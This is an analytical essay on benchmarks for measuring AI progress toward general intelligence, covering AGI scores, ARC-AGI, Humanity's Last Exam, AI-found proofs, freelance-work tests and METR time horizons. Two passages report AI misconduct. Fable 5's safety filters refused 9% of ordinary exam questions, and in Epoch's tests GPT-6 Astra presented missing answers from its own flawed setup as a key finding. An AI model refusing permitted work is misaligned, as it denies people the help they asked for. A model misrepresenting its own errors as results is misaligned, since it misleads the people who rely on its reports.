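Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to match a well-educated adult, and they turned this definition into a score out of 100%. They took the score's ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in three layers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes these as general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One list of the broad abilities has 16 entries, including smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind, not the body's sensors and limbs.

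Each domain is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) is worth 4 points, deduction 2, working out what other people know or believe 2, planning 1 and adaptation 1. GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation, so it scored 7.

The table gives a sample task for each domain and the results that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025.

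| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
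| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

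The definition describes the tasks but doesn't set fixed questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a company to train a model for the test, but two graders may give the same system different scores.

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because they kept nothing from one session to the next. Developers often work around this by giving the model a very long text to read each session, such as all the code for a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails when a job depends on days or weeks of experience.

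No 2026 model has an official score, and in August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 in a good harness would beat GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. Some of the 2025 results are probably out of date. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, which means working out unstated rules from feedback, but GPT-6 Astra has since beaten the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, where players have to do much the same. GPT-5 also scored zero for visual reasoning, which includes reading charts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, reports 73.4% for that model on a chart-reading benchmark, up from 44.8% for Fable 5.1. The page gives no human score, so the result shows rapid progress but not whether the model reads charts as well as people do.

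Memory would be the hardest domain to score today. An agent that saves notes and searches them later could probably name the person it met yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues regard searching a store of documents as another contortion, so they might not give the agent full marks, though a grader who cared only about the answer would.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that ordinary research and engineering could close most of the gaps, but that lasting memory needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja, who co-authored the definition behind the score, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030.

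### How to average an uneven profile

GPT-5's total is the arithmetic mean of its ten domain scores, expressed as percentages:

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) ÷ 10 = 57%.

An arithmetic mean lets a high score make up for a low one. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. GPT-5 had at least one zero, so its progress towards AGI was zero by that measure.

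Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on a family of averages:

M(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p), where s stands for each domain score.

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, weak domains count for more. It becomes the geometric mean at p = 0, which needs a separate formula, and the harmonic mean at p = −1. Fourati calculates M(p) across the whole range from −1 to 1 and averages the results. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. (Fourati used a slightly higher arithmetic mean for GPT-5, 58%, and replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, which is why the paper gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of zero.)

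The argument for this change is that abilities depend on one another. In people, a poor working memory limits reasoning and learning, and being brilliant at mathematics does not make up for it. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its ARC-AGI-2 results of 10% to 18%, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on another hard reasoning test. These similarities are weak support because percentages on different tests do not share a scale.

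However, trivial changes can greatly alter averages that penalize weak domains. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage instead of 0%, its geometric mean would have been about 39%, while its arithmetic mean would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. How the domains are divided matters just as much. The list of 16 broad abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. Combining them in the same way would, without any change to the model, give GPT-5 a score of 20% for long-term memory and a geometric mean of about 54% over nine domains.

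The choice of average doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI by this definition, because each of these averages reaches 100% only when every domain does. It affects only claims about how close a system is, such as Khoja and Hiscott's description of GPT-5 as roughly halfway there. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be crippled by amnesia, and they recommend publishing every domain's score along with the total.

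### Google DeepMind's profiles

The framework that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026 avoids the averaging problem by not producing a total. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed throughout, but they don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware.

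The evaluation has three steps. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, and an independent third party should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, since a system may do well or badly only because the questions are, for example, multiple choice. Testers then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that outperformed 620 of 1,000 people on reasoning would be at the 62nd percentile.

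Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the median on any faculty to struggle with at least some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. They prefer the 99th percentile to the best score in the sample because a single best score depends on luck. However, percentiles don't measure how far a system exceeds the whole sample. A system that beats everyone could be slightly better than the best person or a thousand times better, so the method can't establish superintelligence under any definition that requires a large margin.

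So far this is only a plan for measuring breadth. The published profiles describe three invented systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for four of the ten faculties (metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition). Learning may be among the faculties where today's systems are weakest. Many good tests of the other faculties are public, so models may have trained on them. In September 2026, the AGI Society reviewed the evidence on GPT-6 Astra and likewise noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

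### Humanity's Last Exam

Specialist knowledge is much easier to test. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions with short, checkable answers, and nearly 1,000 experts contributed to it. The questions require graduate-level knowledge of subjects ranging from mathematics to the humanities. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. This is partly why scores were low when the exam came out in early 2025. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8%.

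Scores have risen quickly since then. Anthropic reports that, when using tools, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.7% and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2%. Hardly anyone has graduate-level knowledge of more than a few of these subjects, so the best systems almost certainly know more of the exam's material than any individual. A pool of experts would be a fairer human comparison.

Safety filters make the scores harder to interpret. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5, an earlier model, refused 9% of the questions and still scored 53%, a record at the time. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis lists 55.5% for Fable 5 with an older model, Opus 4.8, as a fallback. The 55.5% is therefore the combined score of two models, and Fable 5 might have scored differently without its filters.

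The exam also contains many mistakes. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question, with help from AI models. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some corrections affected only the worked solution, which does not count towards the score, but others changed the answer. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the target would accept the draft's words if both were the same model. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because different calculation routines on a graphics chip can give slightly different results. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, but a model that gave that answer would have been marked wrong.

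After the corrections, models scored about 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the whole exam and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions with a corrected question or answer. The seven models with published results stayed in the same order, so the faulty exam still ranked them well, but it was a poor guide to how much they knew. Comparing the two gains suggests that the corrections affected about a quarter of the text-only questions. Before correction, even the best model matched the official answer on only 20% of these questions. A system that did the same but answered every other question correctly would score about 79%. If Anthropic used the original answers, Fable 5.2's 74.2% may be close to the highest score that the exam allows.

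This estimate is rough, and the corrections may contain errors too. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence to decide which questions were faulty and how to fix them, which could have shifted some official answers towards the answers models tend to give.

Even a perfect score on Humanity's Last Exam would show breadth across subjects but not across kinds of task, because every item is a closed question with a correct answer. GPT-5 already had 9 of the 10 points for general knowledge and all 10 for mathematics in the AGI score, so the large improvement on the exam since 2025 could hardly raise that score.

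### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

A test that works well on people may measure something else in a machine, as Aguilera Briones warns. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. Psychologists designed these tests for human adults, who share many basic abilities that a machine may lack. The tests are also short and often well known, so a model has probably seen them or something similar in training. A model might pass a test of understanding other people's beliefs by recognising the type of story.

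In digit span tests, for example, psychologists read out a list of digits and ask the person to repeat it, forwards or backwards, to measure how much they can hold in mind. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 models' results on text versions of 13 such tasks with published human data. When repeating nine digits forwards, models were 75% accurate and people 33%. When repeating only three digits backwards, models were 61% accurate and people 96%. The digits stayed visible to the models throughout, so the forward task required only copying. For this reason, Hou and colleagues do not treat these results as measures of memory capacity.

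Hou and colleagues also sorted their tasks into five groups by ability, such as working memory and social reasoning. If working memory is a single ability in machines, a model's results on some working-memory tests should help to predict its result on another. But the five groups predicted scores no more reliably than random groups of the same size. This gives some reason to doubt that a domain score like those of Hendrycks and colleagues describes one real ability of a machine. However, all 54 models had downloadable weights and were much smaller than the leading systems, 51 of them answered without reasoning first, and the five groups are not the same as Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains.

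A low score can mislead as well. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test, people choose the shape that completes a pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that the top models of 2025 did worse than most people when they were shown the pictures. When the models read descriptions of the same puzzles instead, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and did better than most people. Psychologists would normally take a low score on this test as a sign of weak reasoning, but these models' low scores seem to have reflected trouble perceiving the pictures.

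In defence of ability tests, Hendrycks and colleagues treat passing a particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient, and recommend rewording questions or using similar new ones to catch a model that has memorised the answers. Burnell and colleagues reply that their framework concerns what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine can pass without thinking like a person.

Prunty and colleagues accept the objection to human tests and propose a different method. They take thousands of existing benchmark questions and rate how much each question requires each of 18 abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. They then estimate the level of demand at which a system starts to fail. They compare benchmark scores to the high jump, where we learn little from an athlete clearing 85% of attempts unless we know the height of the bar. A language model does the rating. It follows rules that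 experts wrote, and rating a question's difficulty is a different task from answering it, so the method is less circular than it sounds. The method still depends on existing benchmarks, so contamination could inflate the results.

The objection is strongest when a tester uses a score as evidence of a general ability, such as reasoning, that should carry over to other tasks. It is much weaker when the test is the very task people want done. An employer who needs an assistant to remember last week's meeting can check whether it does, without any theory of memory. On the broader inference from scores to other tasks, Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how strength or weakness in each faculty affects performance on real tasks.

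## Depth: what new puzzles and unsolved mathematics show

A system can do well on an exam like Humanity's Last Exam largely by recalling its training data. Depth is the ability to solve problems whose solutions the system cannot recall. Researchers can test it with new puzzles that they keep private, or with questions nobody has answered. In 2026, AI systems went from failing badly at new puzzles to outperforming people on them, and they settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

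### What the ARC-AGI puzzles require

ARC Prize's puzzles follow Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, such as filling every closed shape with red, and apply it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, whose rules have more steps.

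ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so only very basic knowledge helps, such as knowing that objects persist and can block one another. An easy first level lets the player discover how the game works, and later levels combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize published 25 games and kept 110 others private, which are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

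The score depends on how many moves the player needs, including moves spent exploring. For each level,

level score = (human baseline ÷ player's moves)².

A player who needs twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and fails the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%, although it completed 80% of the levels. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but no game can score above 100%. Only moves count, so thinking and writing notes don't lower the score.

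ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public who had not seen it before, and kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it is therefore describing people as a group. A typical person who tried all the games would probably fail some, so a system that completed every game would do better than an average player.

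### From 3% to 100%

In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 90.4% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Some of this improvement may come from training on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly matched numbers to the colours ARC puzzles use, although the prompt had not mentioned the colours. ARC Prize inferred that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. It also noted that a company could have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that even a tiny model, with 76 million weights and trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard.

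Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The four leading models ARC Prize tested at the March 2026 launch scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The table gives later results separately for ARC Prize's standard harness and for what ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, a harness that uses each company's own memory features.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
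| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Two of the figures for Fable 5.2 are less certain than they look. Faisal gives 81.2% for the standard harness, while the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79% in November. ARC Prize does not name the harness for the 97.7% on its results page, but its figures there for the other three recent models match those models' adapter runs.

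### What the gap between harnesses means

With the standard harness, a model loses its hidden reasoning after every move and has to rely on its notes. This seems to have been GPT-6 Astra's main difficulty. Its score hardly varied with the reasoning setting when it used the adapter, but ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, where it did better with reasoning switched off than set to "low". ARC Prize spent $26,098 on the 62.7% run and $18,817 on the 99.9% run with the adapter. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) with the adapter.

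OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once the software preserved its reasoning and condensed its history.

A harness can also raise scores by supplying human knowledge of the games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the rest of the public set. One harness, from Duke University, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer.

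*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how much specialised engineering can achieve. Frieder compressed a model with downloadable weights to fit on a single graphics card and built an agent around it for the ARC competition. The agent tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed and rejected rules. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, while the best score that ARC Prize lists for a DeepSeek model is 5.81%. This comparison is rough because the models and the sets of games differ, but a high score from a purpose-built agent is weaker evidence of the underlying model's ability.

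The provider adapters are general-purpose, so the difference between Astra's two scores does not come from help by people who knew the games. I therefore think the adapter is the fairer harness for comparing Astra with people. The harness also affects how the models rank, since Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness but behind it with the adapter.

ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3, and again after Astra's result, that saturating the test would not be proof of AGI, since real problems are more complex and open-ended than the games. But it had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people even after they learned to finish the games, and Astra did not need more. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can create new ideas.

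### Mathematics problems with known answers

FrontierMath, the benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra scored 98% at the hardest level, is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. A program checks only the final answer to each problem, so a model can get full marks without a complete proof.

First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, tests whole proofs. In October it gave five AI systems ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human help, and they lost marks for wrong answers. Thirty experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them.

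GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built around Astra, solved nine for $1,888, about 50 times the cost. A system based on Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, solved none. The experts also found that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. These results are better evidence of mathematical ability than a score on final answers, but people had already solved all ten problems.

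### The proofs of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had not settled whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call "blowup". On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month. The agents ran on an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, according to the AGI Society. OpenAI then used Astra to translate the proof into a form a computer could check. Such a check confirms that every step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results.

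People disagree about how much of the method came from humans. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents completed an approach that people had already found promising, which is impressive but less so than finding the approach themselves. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger, heavily AI-assisted proof that blowup can happen without an outside force.

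On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis limits how much the count of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, for example, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Alpöge's part in this proof is clearer. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search, starting in a simpler setting and moving to one where it might be possible to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

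The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several independent checking programs. People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, but they can do that without being able to find the proof themselves.

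The third major result came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported. The question, open since the late 1970s, concerns two similar calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Fast methods exist for calculating the determinant of a large table. The new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

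These proofs establish that the statements are true, but they may not explain why. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026), mathematicians said that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had taught them little. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Someone who thinks a mathematician's job is to produce understanding could reasonably say that the machines have done only part of that job.

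### How much this says about general capability

No human had proved these results, so AI has surpassed the best expert, and even all experts pooled, on these problems. The Riemann hypothesis is especially strong evidence because mathematicians had worked on it for 167 years. However, a definition of superintelligence requires this kind of lead across virtually all areas, which a few theorems cannot establish.

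It also matters which system did the work. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 agent-hours, as many as 440 people work in a year. It is therefore fairer to compare them with an organised group than with a single mathematician. Genewein and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes proof among results that are possible today only with a great deal of money and computing power. The AGI Society adds that one cannot credit GPT-6 Astra with abilities that a different, unreleased model showed. On the Riemann hypothesis, Claude and an expert mathematician share the credit. First Proof shows more clearly what a released model can do alone, but its problems are much easier.

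### Whether this is search or reasoning

A sceptic could say that these systems search instead of reasoning. On this view, thousands of agents make attempts, a checker rejects the failures, and the attempt that survives looks like insight. Search has had some success on ARC puzzles. In 2020, a program that tried combinations of hand-written steps solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1. The best entry in a 2025 trial of ARC-AGI-3 scored 12.58% by trying a wide range of moves to find a winning combination.

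But blind search soon becomes hopeless. If a proof has 100 steps with ten options at each, there are 10^100 possible sequences. Ten thousand agents each trying a billion sequences a second for 88 hours would cover only about 3 × 10^18. To find the proof, the agents have to recognise which steps are promising, and doing that well is a large part of what people mean by mathematical reasoning.

Astra's play also looks very different from trial and error. ARC Prize excluded levels that random moves could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, and Astra usually needed fewer moves than people did. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation and used them to plan. In a separate test where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols, writing programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what happened. The score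 does not count thinking, so Astra could have searched extensively between moves, but it still scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off.

Search and reasoning may not be opposites. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, argue that problem-solving is search, in people as well as machines. Their program, which contains no neural network, looks for short rules that explain a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. If they are right, a system's ability to solve problems depends on how well it guides its search, and the leading models now do this very well in mathematics.

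The objection is more convincing as a warning about other fields. An agent can use a proof checker to find out reliably whether it has succeeded, so a company can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Nobody can do that with a legal strategy or a foreign policy. In March 2026, ARC Prize argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if they know enough about it and get exact feedback on whether they are right. Astra's success at games that require almost no prior knowledge casts doubt on whether models need to know the field, but it doesn't show that they can do without exact feedback, because players of these games can also see clearly when they have completed a level.

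## Whole jobs: what tests on paid work and research show

AI systems can get exact feedback on mathematical proofs and ARC Prize's games, but not on most paid work. A client who orders a kitchen design rarely writes down everything that would make it acceptable, and no program can check the result. Paid work also takes much longer than answering a test question. Researchers have therefore started testing AI systems on real projects and measuring how much the systems speed up research.

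### Why a good test score does not guarantee good work

Errors accumulate over a long job. If a job has 50 steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the job without an error only about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, this falls to 36%. A system that notices and repairs its mistakes does better, but tests made of short questions hardly measure that ability.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes other weaknesses of benchmarks as a guide to work. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade and set the difficulty to distinguish new models from old ones, not to compare models with people.

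GPT-5 got 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, but according to a commenter on Hong and colleagues' post, it completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance work. The two percentages measure different things, but nobody could have predicted the Remote Labor Index result from the AGI score.

### Freelance projects

For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects in fields including game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. Most were work that freelancers had already done for clients. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

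An AI agent receives the written brief and files the professional started with, and produces its own version. Trained evaluators compare the two versions and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They use an overall judgement instead, and evaluators agree more than 94% of the time.

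In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private, 41.3% would be about 95 projects. Chance could shift the 41.3% by several percentage points, but it could not explain the rise from 2.5% or the 20-point lead over the other two models.

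A human would probably not score 100% either. A second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first, and the freelancers who sold their past work to the researchers may have picked their better projects. In building the index, Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require physical labour or dealing with other people, which probably raises the machines' scores. They also excluded back-end programming (work on the parts of a website that users don't see), which probably lowers the scores, because programming is one of the machines' strengths.

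A client has to check which of the agent's versions are acceptable, so the percentage saved is lower than the automation rate. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, and it costs $40 to have an agent attempt the project and a person check the result. If the client hires the freelancer whenever the agent fails, the average cost at a 41.3% success rate is $40 + 0.587 × $200, or about $157. At 2.5% it is $235, which is more than the freelancer charges. Using the agent saves money here only if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. A system can therefore improve for years with little economic effect and then become useful quite suddenly.

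### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders score the AI's work against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task to the AI. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task.

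Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including two new ones, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

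The models failed mostly because of poor judgement. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In November, models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to check itself may not help much.

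A score of 65% doesn't mean 65% of the job is done, because the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones. The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends partly on how Epoch chose the tasks. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once AI masters them makes AI look less capable than it is across the whole job.

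### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays experts to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the experts took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half.

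For example, suppose the curve for an agent gives these predictions:

| Time an expert needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% |
| 1 hour | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 30% |

The agent's 50% time horizon is four hours, but its 80% horizon is about 25 minutes. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across four-hour tasks, so the agent's chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

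GPT-4 had a time horizon of 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026, according to Understanding AI. In November, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

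Long horizons are hard to measure because few tasks are difficult enough. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR acknowledges that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and by May it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When an agent solves nearly everything, the estimate of where its success would fall to 50% depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. Longer tasks are expensive to add. Having three experts each do 50 week-long tasks would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless extended the test to much longer tasks.

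The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Increasing the horizon by the same multiple can also require different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

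The horizon depends even more on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. By contrast, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's comparison relies on converting benchmark scores into horizons, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across paid work.

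METR rejects the idea that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can do any eight-hour job. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the experts it times are new to each project. An employee who knows the code and the customers could do much more in eight hours than a newcomer. The November update also included tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

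### How much AI speeds up AI research

Companies now use AI to develop better AI, so the pace of their progress is also evidence of what their systems can do. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have surprised them if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

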